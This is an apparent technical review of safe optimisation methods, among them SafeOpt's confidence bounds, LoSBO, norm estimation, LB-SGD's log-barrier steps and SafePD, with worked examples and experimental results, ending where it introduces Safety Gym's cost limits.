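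The kernel k(x, xᵢ) is a bump around the setting xᵢ, highest at xᵢ and fading with distance. The theory covers functions that are weighted sums of such bumps, s(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a weighted sum is ‖s‖² = ΣᵢΣⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Suppose the slack is 3 at one setting and −3 at another, and each bump has height 1. If the settings are so far apart that their kernel value is 0, two bumps with weights 3 and −3 produce these values, and the norm is √18, about 4.2. If the settings are close together, with a kernel value of 0.9, the bumps nearly cancel, so the weights have to be 30 and −30, and the norm rises to √180, about 13.4. A function therefore has a large norm if it takes large values or changes quickly compared with the kernel.

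Most test functions in the audit had a norm of 10. With R, λ and δ all set to 0.01, as in the main comparison, the formula gives a β of about 10.4 after the first query, and nearly all of that comes from B.

### Why the software uses a fixed number

Published implementations set β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to the older formulas for β, which contained large constants or depended on the maximum information the queries could yield, a quantity that is awkward to compute. These formulas often gave bounds so wide that the search could not proceed.

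A β of 2 gives about 95% confidence at a single setting, and only if the slack function is a random draw from the model. SafeOpt's guarantee has to cover all settings at once for one fixed, unknown function. No constant suits every function, because the formula gives a β above 10 for a function with a norm of 10 and above 100 for one with a norm of 100. The proof does not apply if β is smaller than the formula's value.

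Users cannot find a good constant by trial and error either, because each error would be an unsafe query.

### What happened with β = 2

The first experiment tested the bounds without running a search. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and made 10,000 data sets for each, with 100 randomly placed measurements per data set and a noise variance of 0.01. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the function ever left the band μ ± 2σ. On average, it did so for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, not far below the maximum possible with that average, so the band failed nearly every time for some functions and hardly ever for others.

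A function can leave the band without causing harm, for instance by rising above it. The second experiment therefore ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each function. The researchers set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that each problem had both safe and unsafe regions. They supplied a correct Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the true function plus 10%. The table gives the results for SafeOpt with β = 2, SafeOpt with the proven formula and three values of B, and LoSBO, the second of the new algorithms.

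| | β = 2 | Formula, B = 2.5 | Formula, B = 10 (true norm) | Formula, B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that never got started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Searches with an unsafe query, average over functions | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches with an unsafe query, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final score, as a share of the best possible | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

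The final score counts only the margin above the safety threshold, so 0% means a setting that is barely safe.

Fiedler and colleagues emphasise the result for the worst of the 100 functions, where 2,862 of 10,000 searches were unsafe. On a typical function, β = 2 did much better. The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most δ for every function that meets its assumptions, so the worst case is the right test. In the column for B = 2.5, the average failure rate of 0.859% is within the permitted 1%, but on one function the search failed more than 13 times as often as permitted.

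### Real-β-SafeOpt and its price

The first of the two proposals, which Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt, uses the proven formula and leaves the rest of SafeOpt unchanged. Computing the determinant takes time when there are many data points, but a search on a real machine rarely has many.

With the true norm, Real-β-SafeOpt made no unsafe query in a million searches, although δ = 0.01 would have allowed failures in 10,000 of them. The proven bounds are evidently still wider than these functions required, and the extra width can keep a search from starting. After one measurement at the seed, the model's standard deviation there is about 0.1, so the lower bound lies about 1 below the prediction with β = 10.4, compared with 0.2 with β = 2. If the seed has less slack than that, the search cannot certify any neighbour until repeated measurements narrow the interval. Almost a third of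 the searches never started, and the share rose to more than two thirds when B was set to twice the true norm. A user who does not know the norm therefore cannot simply choose a very large B to be safe.

There is also no obvious way to choose B, the upper bound on the norm. Mathematicians can express the norm in several ways, such as the limit of a series of lower bounds or, for many kernels, a weighted sum over the function's frequencies that gives rapid oscillations the most weight. An engineer may know the length of the rail and the strength of the motor, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical case where anyone has derived such a bound from this kind of knowledge.

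The kernel's length scale also has to be right. In another test, the researchers set it four times too long, which amounts to assuming that the function changes much more slowly than it does. They report unsafe queries in 12.57% of all searches, and in 943 of 10,000 searches (9.43%) on the worst function. These figures cannot both be correct, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1%. Using a different type of kernel with the correct length scale made almost no difference to performance.

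### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the norm at all. LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, chooses its queries as SafeOpt does but certifies settings differently. After a query at x returns the reading y, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

where E is the largest error that a measurement can have. As in the first cart-pole example, the rule takes the lowest slack consistent with the reading and subtracts the largest possible fall. If L and E are correct, every query is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

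The Gaussian process still helps choose which certified setting to try next, but it is no longer used to determine which settings count as safe. A bad kernel or β can waste queries but cannot cause an unsafe one, so users can tune β freely, even during a search.

LoSBO thus removes two assumptions, the bound on the norm and the match between function and kernel. It still needs a Lipschitz constant, as the original SafeOpt does, and it adds a requirement for a hard limit on the noise. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, so the user has to choose a cutoff, which brings back a small probability of failure. The rule also uses each reading separately, so repeated measurements of the same setting do not average out the noise as they do in a Gaussian process.

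The choice of E allows some freedom. If readings of the cart's slack are off by at most 1 centimetre, E = 1 ensures that the true slack is never negative, but a setting with a true slack of 0.5 may give a reading of −0.5 and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. With E = 2, every newly certified setting has a true slack of at least 1, so its readings are never negative. Doubling E thus also satisfies the stricter definition of safety, which applies the limit to each noisy outcome.

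There is no theorem about how much of the reachable region LoSBO explores, because SafeOpt's proof relies on a link between the model and the safe set that LoSBO does not have. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO would explore badly on some unusual functions, but they did not encounter any. In their tests, with 20 queries per search, it found better settings than Real-β-SafeOpt did. They attribute this to running LoSBO with β = 2, which is too optimistic for functions with a norm of 10. This optimism makes the search bolder, and in LoSBO it is harmless. LoSBO made no unsafe queries, but the researchers had computed L from the true function, so this result confirms the proof without showing how LoSBO would do with a guessed constant.

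LoSBO still needs a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. The certified region consists of the seeds and a ball of radius (y − E)/L around each queried setting. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by running a local search for the most promising point inside each ball. On one-parameter functions, it did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The researchers also ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten inputs, but compared it there only with random search.

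### Can an engineer judge the constant?

The safety guarantee now depends on L. If L is too low, the search can make an unsafe query without any warning in the data. Suppose the engineer believes that the cart's slack changes by at most 10 centimetres per unit of weight, and sets E = 1. In fact, the slack falls by 5 centimetres per unit between the weights −6 and −7, and by 20 centimetres per unit beyond −7.

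1. At the seed, −6, the search reads a slack of 12. It certifies settings up to (12 − 1)/10 = 1.1 units away, so as far as −7.1.
2. It tries −7.1, where the true slack is 5, and reads 5. The query was safe, and the slack fell by only 6.4 per unit on the way, which is consistent with the assumed limit of 10.
3. From there it certifies another (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4 units, as far as −7.5. The true slack at −7.5 is −3.

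With the correct value, L = 20, the first step would have reached only −6.55, and no later step could have crossed the boundary at −7.35.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that control engineers can judge such a constant. Their field has long used bounds on slopes and noise, and an engineer can derive a value from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. The constant is also easier to interpret than a norm bound. If an engineer claims "at most 10 centimetres per unit of weight" for the cart, a colleague can dispute the figure or check it in a simulator, whereas "a norm of at most 10" depends on the kernel and corresponds to nothing directly observable. Stenger and colleagues list one use on vehicles, in which engineers tuned a car's steering controller with a Lipschitz-based method.

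Others doubt that the constant is any easier to obtain. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, agree that it is more interpretable than the norm but say it is "likewise typically unknown". Berkenkamp and colleagues removed it from SafeOpt for their quadrotor for the same reason. Stenger and colleagues, two of whom (Menn and Trimpe) helped to develop LoSBO, suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation but concede that finding an upper bound is not trivial.

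Fiedler and colleagues stress that estimating the constant from measurements does not solve the problem, because those measurements must already be safe. In the example above, the steep part begins shortly before the boundary, so the safe queries provide little information about it. Controllers can easily behave like this, since a small change in a weight can make a stable robot unstable.

LoSBO is easier to justify than the original SafeOpt, because both need the Lipschitz constant L but SafeOpt also needs the norm. Its advantage over Berkenkamp and colleagues' version is smaller. That version needs the norm but not L, so switching to LoSBO replaces one unknown number with another, though an engineer can at least check L against a simulation.

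### Estimating the norm from data

Another group, led by Abdullah Tokmak and Dominik Baumann at Aalto University in Finland, kept the norm but tried to learn it during the search. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, estimate an upper bound on the norm from the data. They let the estimate differ between regions, so one complicated region does not make the search too conservative everywhere. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, add statistical guarantees for the estimate and a safety proof for the search that uses it. They tested the method on reinforcement learning policies in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, and report better performance and safety than earlier methods.

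Safety requires an upper bound on the norm, but data naturally give a lower one. In the earlier example with two nearby settings, exact readings of 3 and −3 prove that the norm is at least 13.4. Further readings can raise this bound but never lower it, and the function may vary much more between readings than they show. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) makes the same point about finite data in general. It describes earlier heuristics that extrapolate from the lower bound's growth as points are added, one of which assumes an exponential curve.

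An upper estimate therefore needs an extra assumption about what kind of function is likely. Tokmak and colleagues (2026) describe existing methods for bounding the norm or the Lipschitz constant from data as either heuristic or valid only on average over a population of functions. SafeOpt's theorem is stronger because it covers each function separately. The audit's results for B = 2.5 illustrate the difference, with a failure rate below 1% on average but 13% on one function.

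### Replacing formulas with samples

In December 2025, the Aalto group turned to a different assumption, the one about noise. The proven formula for β requires noise whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, or rarer. Radar sensors and network delays can produce large errors more often than that, and the size of the error may also depend on the setting. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, require only that the user can draw random samples from the noise distribution. Before each query, the program draws a number of samples and takes the largest absolute value as its bound on the noise. Scenario theory, a branch of statistics, gives the number of samples required. For a single function, it is the smallest m with

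(1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ 6κ/(π²t²),

where ν is the permitted probability that the noise exceeds the bound, κ is the permitted probability of an unlucky set of samples, and t is the number of the query. With ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, as in the experiments, m is 71 for the first query and 171 for the two-hundredth.

These noise bounds replace the noise term in β, but the norm remains, and the method still assumes that the user knows it. The method also uses the norm in place of the Lipschitz constant to limit how fast the slack can change. In the experiments, the norm was set to 1.

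In one simulated example, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the setting. The classic bounds led to an unsafe query and the new ones did not. However, the researchers gave the classic bounds a noise limit R of 0.00001, far below the actual noise at all but the smallest settings, so the failure may be due more to the wrong R than to the heavy tails. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 queries without a violation.

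The April 2026 paper by Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues goes further and removes both the norm and the Lipschitz constant. It assumes instead that the unknown function is a random draw from a model, which the user defines by choosing a set of basic shapes and a probability distribution for their weights. The program draws many random functions from this model and adjusts each one as little as possible to fit the measurements, after allowing for sampled noise. At each setting, the lowest and highest values among these functions become the confidence bounds. The shapes may include sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz constant rules out.

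On a grid of 1,000 settings, the basic theory requires 21,338 sampled functions. Only 41 of them touched the edge of the band, and removing any of the others would not have changed the band. A refined version therefore counts the functions that determine the band, then checks whether the sample was large enough. It needed 674 functions in its final batch and 1,877 in total.

The researchers tested the method on a real Furuta pendulum, which is attached to a motor-driven rotating arm and has to balance upright. They tuned two controller weights, with limits of 90 degrees on the arm's angle and 45 degrees on the pendulum's. In 20 iterations, the search violated neither limit and found a controller that oscillated much less than the first one. The method's guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's because it applies to each query separately. The researchers set ν = 0.1, which allows each query to be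 unsafe with a probability of up to 10%, so about two unsafe queries in 20 would have been consistent with the guarantee.

An engineer can plot some of the sampled functions and ask whether the real system might look like them, which is easier than judging a norm. But if the model's functions are smoother than the real one, the bounds will be too narrow, as they were in the audit when the length scale was wrong. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

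In their September 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues find that most applications still use a fixed β. They judge that such heuristics "often invalidate theoretical guarantees" but may still make a search usefully cautious. They also cite Wischnewski and colleagues, who reported safety violations caused by wrong kernel settings. The audit reached much the same conclusion about SafeOpt in practice, which is unsurprising because the two papers share authors. On this view, the quadrotor's thirty safe flights with β = 2 are evidence that a cautious search worked on that drone, and SafeOpt's theorem does not strengthen that evidence. A cautious search without a guarantee may be enough where an occasional unsafe query is acceptable, although other methods are designed for that case and limit the number or rate of failures.

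## LB-SGD: a barrier that keeps each step inside the constraint

Two things besides the grid limit SafeOpt to a few parameters. With common kernels, the number of queries it needs can rise exponentially with the number of parameters, and the computing time of a Gaussian process rises with the cube of the number of measurements. *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (Usmanova and Levy, 2025) puts the usual practical limit for Bayesian methods at about 15 parameters and 200 measurements.

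LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent) starts from a safe setting, measures how the score and the slack change nearby, takes a step uphill and repeats. It does not use a Gaussian process, and each step takes little computing time even with many parameters. In their largest test, Usmanova and colleagues trained a robot-navigation policy with about 588,400 parameters.

### Adding the constraint to the score

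A search that simply followed the slope of the score would often run into the safety boundary, because the best settings tend to lie there. LB-SGD therefore climbs a different function:

B(x) = f(x) + η log s(x)

The positive number η sets the weight of the second term, called a log barrier. The logarithm of the slack is 0 at a slack of 1, −2.3 at 0.1 and −6.9 at 0.001, and it falls without limit as the slack approaches zero. B is therefore low near the boundary, however high the score is there. With several constraints, B contains one log barrier for each.

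The logarithm of s has the slope ∇s/s, so the slope of B is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) + η ∇s(x)/s(x).

The first term points towards higher scores, and the second points towards more slack and grows as the slack shrinks. If η is 0.1 and the slack changes by 1 per unit of distance, the second term has size 0.1 at a slack of 1 and size 10 at a slack of 0.01.

The search stays safe because of the rule that sets the length of each step. Even with the barrier, a step of fixed length from inside the safe region could cross the boundary.

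### A step that uses at most half the slack

If the slack falls at rate r in the direction of the step and has the smoothness constant M, a step of length a leaves a slack of at least s − ra − Ma²/2, as before. LB-SGD requires at least half the slack to remain, which gives

ra + Ma²/2 ≤ s/2.

Solving this quadratic inequality for a gives

a ≤ s / (r + √(r² + sM)).

The square root is never larger than r + √(sM), so the search can safely use the simpler and slightly shorter limit

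a ≤ s / (2r + √(sM)).

In the earlier cart example, the slack at the seed is 12 centimetres, r is 2 and M is 4. The smoothness bound reached zero after 2 units. The new rule permits a step of 12/(4 + √48), about 1.1 units, which leaves a slack of at least about 7.4 centimetres. With several constraints, the search computes this limit for each and uses the smallest.

Each step starts from a safe point and leaves at least half the slack, so the next point is safe too. This holds for a step in any direction, so a badly estimated direction can waste queries but cannot cause an unsafe one, as long as the search does not underestimate r or overestimate s.

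When measurements are noisy, the search replaces the slack with a cautious estimate, which is the average of n readings minus (σ/√n)·√ln(1/δ′), where σ is the size of the noise and δ′ is the failure probability allowed for a single estimate. It replaces r with a similar upper estimate. A search with one constraint makes three such estimates per step, so a total failure probability of 5% over 100 steps leaves δ′ = 0.05/300 for each. If σ is 2 centimetres and the search averages 25 readings, an average slack of 12 centimetres then counts as 10.8 centimetres.

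*Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2020) described an earlier version of the method, which limited the step to s/(2L), where s is the slack and L is the Lipschitz constant. If the slack is 100 − x², its slope is 0 in the centre and 20 in magnitude at the edge, so L is 20 and the permitted step from the centre is 2.5. The new rule uses the smoothness constant, which is 2 everywhere, and permits a step of 7.1 from the centre.

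The step also has a second limit. The slope of B changes quickly near the boundary, so a step that is safe may still go too far and make B worse. Usmanova and colleagues show that, as long as half the slack remains, the slope of B changes along the step by at most

M₂ = M_f + 10ηM/s + 8ηr²/s²

per unit of distance, where M_f is the smoothness constant of the score. They limit the length of the step to ‖∇B‖/M₂, which ensures that B does not fall if the slopes are exact. LB-SGD uses whichever of the two limits is shorter.

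### A search that starts at 0 and approaches 0.9

For example, the task might be to maximise x while keeping 1 − x positive, with η = 0.1 and exact measurements. The score and the slack are both linear in x, so M and M_f are zero, and r is 1. The half-slack limit is then s/2, and the second limit is s²/0.8 times the slope of B.

| x | Slack | Slope of B | Half-slack limit | Second limit | Next x |
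|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.797 |
| 0.797 | 0.203 | 0.508 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.823 |
| 0.823 | 0.177 | 0.435 | 0.088 | 0.017 | 0.840 |

The half-slack limit determines the first step. The two limits are equal at the second step, and after that the other limit is shorter. Late in the search, each step covers about an eighth of the remaining distance to 0.9.

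With only the half-slack limit, the search would go from 0.75 to 0.875 and then to 0.9375, past the top of B. The slope there points backwards, and the next steps lead to about 0.906, 0.859 and 0.930. All these points are safe, but the search would keep jumping back and forth around 0.9.

The search approaches x = 0.9 because the slope, 1 − 0.1/(1 − x), is zero there. The best safe score is at the boundary, x = 1, so the barrier lowers the final score by 0.1. More generally, if the score rises at rate q towards the boundary and the slack falls at rate r, the search stops where the slack is ηr/q. A smaller η lets the search get closer to the boundary, and with η = 0.01 it would stop at 0.99.

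Starting with a tiny η is a bad idea because the barrier then has almost no effect until the search is very close to the boundary, where steps are short. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues start with a larger η and multiply it by 0.7 or 0.85 every few steps, which they found works better than a fixed value.

### Measuring slopes without leaving the safe region

LB-SGD estimates a slope by trying points at a small distance ν from the current setting, in random directions. For a direction u of length 1, it measures the function at x and at x + νu, and calculates

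d · [F(x + νu) − F(x)]/ν · u,

where F is a noisy reading and d is the number of parameters. It then averages the results over n directions.

The fraction is the rate of change along u. It includes only the part of the slope that lies in that direction. Averaged over all directions, that part is 1/d of the whole, so the formula multiplies by d. In the example above, the slack is 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0.4 at x = 0.6. With ν = 0.1, the estimated slope is (0.4 − 0.5)/0.1 = −1, which is correct.

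Many optimisers draw these test points from a normal distribution, but that occasionally produces a point far away, possibly deep in the unsafe region. Usmanova and colleagues instead place all test points on a sphere of radius ν and limit the radius to

ν ≤ s / (2‖∇s‖ + √(sM)).

This is the half-slack rule again, but with the full steepness of the slack in place of r because the test points lie in every direction. Every test point therefore keeps at least half the current slack. The search has not yet measured the steepness when it sets the radius, but it can use the Lipschitz constant instead, which is an upper limit on the steepness. In the example, the radius can be at most 0.25 at x = 0.5 and 0.05 at x = 0.9.

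Two further limits on the radius concern accuracy. If the function curves, the average over the sphere gives the slope of a slightly smoothed version of the function. This slope can differ from the true one by up to νM, so the radius has to be small enough to keep the error below the accuracy of the search.

### Why noise is expensive near the boundary

The slope of B has the slack in a denominator, so the same measurement error changes the slope more when the slack is small. Suppose η = 0.1, the slack has slope −1, and its reading is off by 0.01. At a slack of 1, the barrier term in the slope has size 0.1, and the error changes it by about 0.001. At a slack of 0.1, the term has size 1, and the error changes it by about 0.1, a hundred times as much. Averaging n readings divides the error by √n, so bringing the change back down to about 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many readings.

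Shrinking the sphere also magnifies the effect of measurement error on the estimated slope. If the difference between two readings is off by 0.01, the slope is off by 0.02 at a radius of 0.5 and by 0.2 at a radius of 0.05. Very close to the boundary, a slack reading may be zero or negative, which makes the barrier term infinite or points it the wrong way. The program used in the experiments replaces any slack reading below a small positive number with that number.

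The search therefore has to keep some distance from the boundary, and not only for safety. If the cautious estimate of the slack reached zero, the permitted step would have length zero and the search would stop there for good. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimate never falls below cη. For m constraints,

c = ½ · (l / (4L(2m + 1)))ᵐ,

where l measures how steeply the slacks can rise together near the boundary. In the most favourable case, l = L, the constant is 1/24 for one constraint but only about 1/44,000 for three. The guaranteed distance shrinks very quickly as constraints are added, and the number of steps in the theorems grows accordingly. The synthetic tests below ran with up to eight constraints, so the real behaviour is probably much better than this proof suggests.

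### What the method assumes

| Assumption | What can fail without it |
|---|---|
| The starting point is safe by a margin | The first query may be unsafe, and from a point exactly on the boundary the permitted step has length zero |
| The user knows upper limits on the smoothness and Lipschitz constants | A step or a test point may cross the boundary |
| Readings of the score and the slack have independent errors of known size that average out to zero and are rarely extreme | The search may overestimate the slack and take an unsafe step |
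| Near the boundary, some direction increases every slack that is almost used up | The search stays safe but may get stuck |
| The safe region has a limited size | The search stays safe, but the limits on the number of queries no longer hold |

The half-slack rule can keep a step safe even when the smoothness constant M is set somewhat too low. In the cart example, the search used M = 4 and moved 1.1 units. If the true value were 16, the slack could fall to about 0.2 centimetres, which is still safe, but at 20 it could fall to −2.3 centimetres, which violates the constraint.

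Usmanova and colleagues argue that M is easier to estimate than L because it depends less on the size of the safe region. They say M can be estimated even for neural networks with smooth activation functions, but concede that these estimates may also be far too high. The advantage is less clear for a physical machine, because an engineer may know that the slack changes by at most 10 centimetres per unit of weight but have little idea how quickly that rate can change. The method also assumes that the slack has no sudden jumps or sharp corners.

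The assumption about directions near the boundary excludes narrow corridors. If a setting is too close to a temperature limit on one side and a pressure limit on the other, any move away from one limit brings it closer to the other. The two barrier terms then push in opposite directions, and the permitted steps become tiny.

### How many queries it takes, and the price of safety

The theorems cover two main cases. In a convex problem, the score has no separate peaks and the safe region has no dents or gaps, so a search that keeps climbing reaches the best safe setting. In a non-convex problem, the theorem guarantees only that the search reaches a point where no small safe move would noticeably improve the score. The tolerance in both cases is ε, which is proportional to η apart from a logarithmic factor.

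The limit for non-convex problems follows from the noise calculation. Near the end of the search, the slack may be as small as a multiple of η, and the slope of B has to be accurate to about η. An error of σ/√n in the slack changes the barrier term by about ησ/(√n·s²), which is σ/(√n·η) when s is about η. Keeping this below η takes on the order of 1/η⁴ readings per step. Estimating slopes from values alone multiplies the number by d². Each step raises B by at least a multiple of η³, so the search takes on the order of 1/η³ steps. The product is

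- d²/ε⁷ queries for non-convex problems;
- d²/ε⁶ for convex problems, which take only about 1/ε² steps.

Doubling the number of parameters thus multiplies the limit by four, a modest increase compared with exponential growth. Halving ε, to get a more accurate result, raises the limit much more, by a factor of 128 in the non-convex case and 64 in the convex one. If the problem is also strongly convex, meaning that B curves downwards at some minimum rate everywhere, the version of the paper published in 2024 lowers the order of the limit from d²/ε⁵ to d²/ε⁴.

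Usmanova and colleagues measure how many more queries safety requires by comparing these numbers with those for methods that know the constraint in advance and only have to learn the score. For convex problems, a 2016 method by Bach and Perchet needs on the order of d²/ε³ queries, so safety multiplies the number of queries by a factor of 1/ε³, which is a thousand at ε = 0.1. Usmanova and colleagues give the same factor for strongly convex problems, but their own improved limit reduces it to 1/ε². For non-convex problems the factor is d/ε³, though part of this comes from LB-SGD's harder feedback. The method it is compared with can measure two points with identical noise, which cancels when it subtracts one reading from the other.

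These factors come from comparing two upper limits. Usmanova and colleagues know of no proof that a safe search with an unknown constraint has to be this slow, so some of the slowdown may come from the barrier rather than the safety requirement.

### Tests against SafeOpt and LineBO

The main alternative for problems with many parameters was LineBO, which Kirschner and colleagues presented in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019). LineBO draws a line through the current setting, runs Bayesian optimisation only along that line, and then draws another line through the new setting. The safe version uses SafeOpt to search each line. The line may follow a random direction, a single parameter or an estimated uphill direction. Searching a fine grid along one line takes little computation, however many parameters there are. Kirschner and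 colleagues proved that the constrained version is safe, but their proof that the search reaches the optimum covers only problems without constraints.

Usmanova and colleagues ran three kinds of synthetic problem on a laptop, averaging over ten searches each. In the first, the score rose towards a target outside a box-shaped safe region, so the best setting was a corner of the box. The second used the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a curved valley, inside two overlapping balls. The third had a single smooth peak just outside an ellipsoidal safe region. For SafeOpt with more than two parameters, they used a variant that replaces the grid with a heuristic search. Computing times, in seconds, were as follows:

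| Problem | Parameters | SafeOpt | LineBO | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Box | 4 | 212.5 | 40.8 | 0.8 |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 63.0 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| Single peak | 10 | not run | 298.1 | 2.2 |
| Single peak | 20 | not run | 1,038.5 | 2.7 |

The box problem was harder than the Rosenbrock problem for the Bayesian methods because they fit a separate Gaussian process to each constraint, and a box with four parameters has eight constraints.

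These times matter less on a real machine, where running each trial can take much longer than choosing it. LineBO's 17 minutes covered more than a thousand queries, so each took at most about a second to compute, while a single trial on the cart lasts 30 seconds. How good a setting each method finds with a given number of queries is more important. With four parameters, LB-SGD clearly beat both other methods on the box. On the Rosenbrock problem, it beat SafeOpt and roughly matched LineBO. The graphs show the best score so far for the two Bayesian methods but the current score for LB-SGD, which if anything favours the Bayesian methods.

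On the single-peak problem, LineBO struggled because a random line through a point on the boundary often contains no direction that raises the score without reducing the slack. Suppose there are two parameters, and the direction that raises the score fastest is 170 degrees away from the one that raises the slack fastest. Only a 10-degree sector then satisfies both requirements, and a random line passes through it about once in 18 draws. The sector narrows as the search approaches the constrained optimum, where the two directions are exactly opposite. LineBO can therefore reach a boundary point that isn't the optimum and then draw many lines in a row that offer no safe improvement. Usmanova and colleagues add that suitable directions become harder to find as the number of parameters grows.

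LB-SGD avoids this trap because its barrier keeps it away from the boundary as it moves sideways towards the optimum. When the researchers enlarged the safe region to include the peak, LineBO no longer had this problem and could still be very efficient, and none of the methods violated a constraint.

The tests barely examine LB-SGD's main weakness, its sensitivity to noise, because the noise in the box problem had a standard deviation of only 0.001. LineBO is also no longer the strongest competing method in general. *BOIDS* (2024) describes LineBO's performance as uncompetitive with recent methods for problems with many parameters, and suggests that this is partly because it uses random directions. But those newer methods were mostly built for problems without safety constraints.

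LB-SGD is fast, but it doesn't search for the best reachable setting. If a safe region contains two peaks, SafeOpt is guaranteed to find the higher one eventually, as long as it can certify a path there. LB-SGD climbs whichever peak its slopes lead to, and its measurements give no sign of a higher one. Starting from several safe seeds would help, but the user must know each one in advance. The user also has to choose the initial η, how quickly to lower it and how many steps to take at each value.

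### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Usmanova and Levy remove the barrier, which avoids dividing by the slack. Their method, SafePD, maximises f(x) + λs(x), where λ is the weight given to the slack s(x). When λ is large, the best setting has plenty of slack. As λ falls, the best setting moves towards the constraint boundary, and at one particular value of λ it is the constrained optimum. SafePD starts with λ large enough to be safe and lowers it in small steps, so that each new best setting lies within the region around the previous one that is already certified as safe using the Lipschitz constant.

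Suppose the score is −(x − 2)²/2 and the slack is 1 − x. For a given weight λ on the slack, the best setting is x = 2 − λ. A search that starts at x = 0 can begin with λ = 2, because 0 is the best setting for that weight. At each step, the method lowers λ by an eighth of the current slack. The settings are then 0, 0.125, 0.234 and so on, approaching the constrained optimum at 1.

The slope of this function is ∇f + λ∇s, which stays well behaved near the boundary. The search must still measure the slack there, but only to an accuracy of about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² readings instead of 1/ε⁴. The table compares total measurements, assuming each one returns noisy slopes as well as values.

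| Problem | LB-SGD | SafePD, one constraint | SafePD, several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Convex | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ |
| Non-convex | 1/ε⁷ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁷ |

With a single constraint, the barrier therefore accounts for a good part of the queries LB-SGD needs. SafePD's advantage shrinks with several constraints, because SafePD has to merge them into one function and smooth out its corners. For non-convex problems, the advantage disappears.

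Usmanova and Levy tested LB-SGD and SafePD on small synthetic problems, which they call only illustrative. In the convex test, which had two parameters, SafePD was clearly better and more stable when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but not when it was 0.01. SafePD is also more complicated to run, because every change in the weight on the constraint requires a complete search, and non-convex problems add a third nested loop.

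Other researchers have used the barrier in extremum-seeking control, where a controller constantly makes small changes to its input to find which direction improves performance. *Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) compares three such controllers in a simulation with one parameter, where the best safe value was −1 and anything above it was unsafe. The first controller had no constraint and went to 0. The second, with a different kind of safety function, reached −1 but slightly crossed the limit on the way. The log-barrier controller never crossed the limit and stopped just short of it. As in the example with 0.9, the remaining gap shrinks as the barrier weight is reduced.

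*Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (2025) also uses only function values and covers non-convex problems, including those with equality constraints. It treats the search as a system to be steered towards a point that satisfies the constraints. This is a weaker goal than LB-SGD's, because the queries along the way may be unsafe.

The case for giving up Gaussian processes when there are many parameters has also weakened. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 parameters, using a model that assumes the score is a linear function of suitably transformed inputs. A model this simple can guide a search towards good scores, but it could certify safety only if the slack were also linear in the transformed inputs.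 That is a much stronger assumption than a limit on how fast the slack's slope can change.

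## Safety Gym: constraints kept during training and constraints met on average

LB-SGD's synthetic tests had at most 20 parameters. A neural-network policy can have hundreds of thousands, and each query requires observing a robot follow the policy over many runs. To test the method at that scale, Usmanova and colleagues used tasks from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a benchmark for agents that should respect safety limits while they are learning.

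### A robot, a goal and 25 unsafe steps

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes three simulated robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car steers with two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. In PointGoal1, Point has to reach a series of goals without entering hazards, circles marked on the ground. Other tasks add fragile vases, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a policy cannot memorise a route.

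The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it. The cost is 1 at each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit on the expected total cost is 25, so the slack is

s(x) = 25 − E[C],

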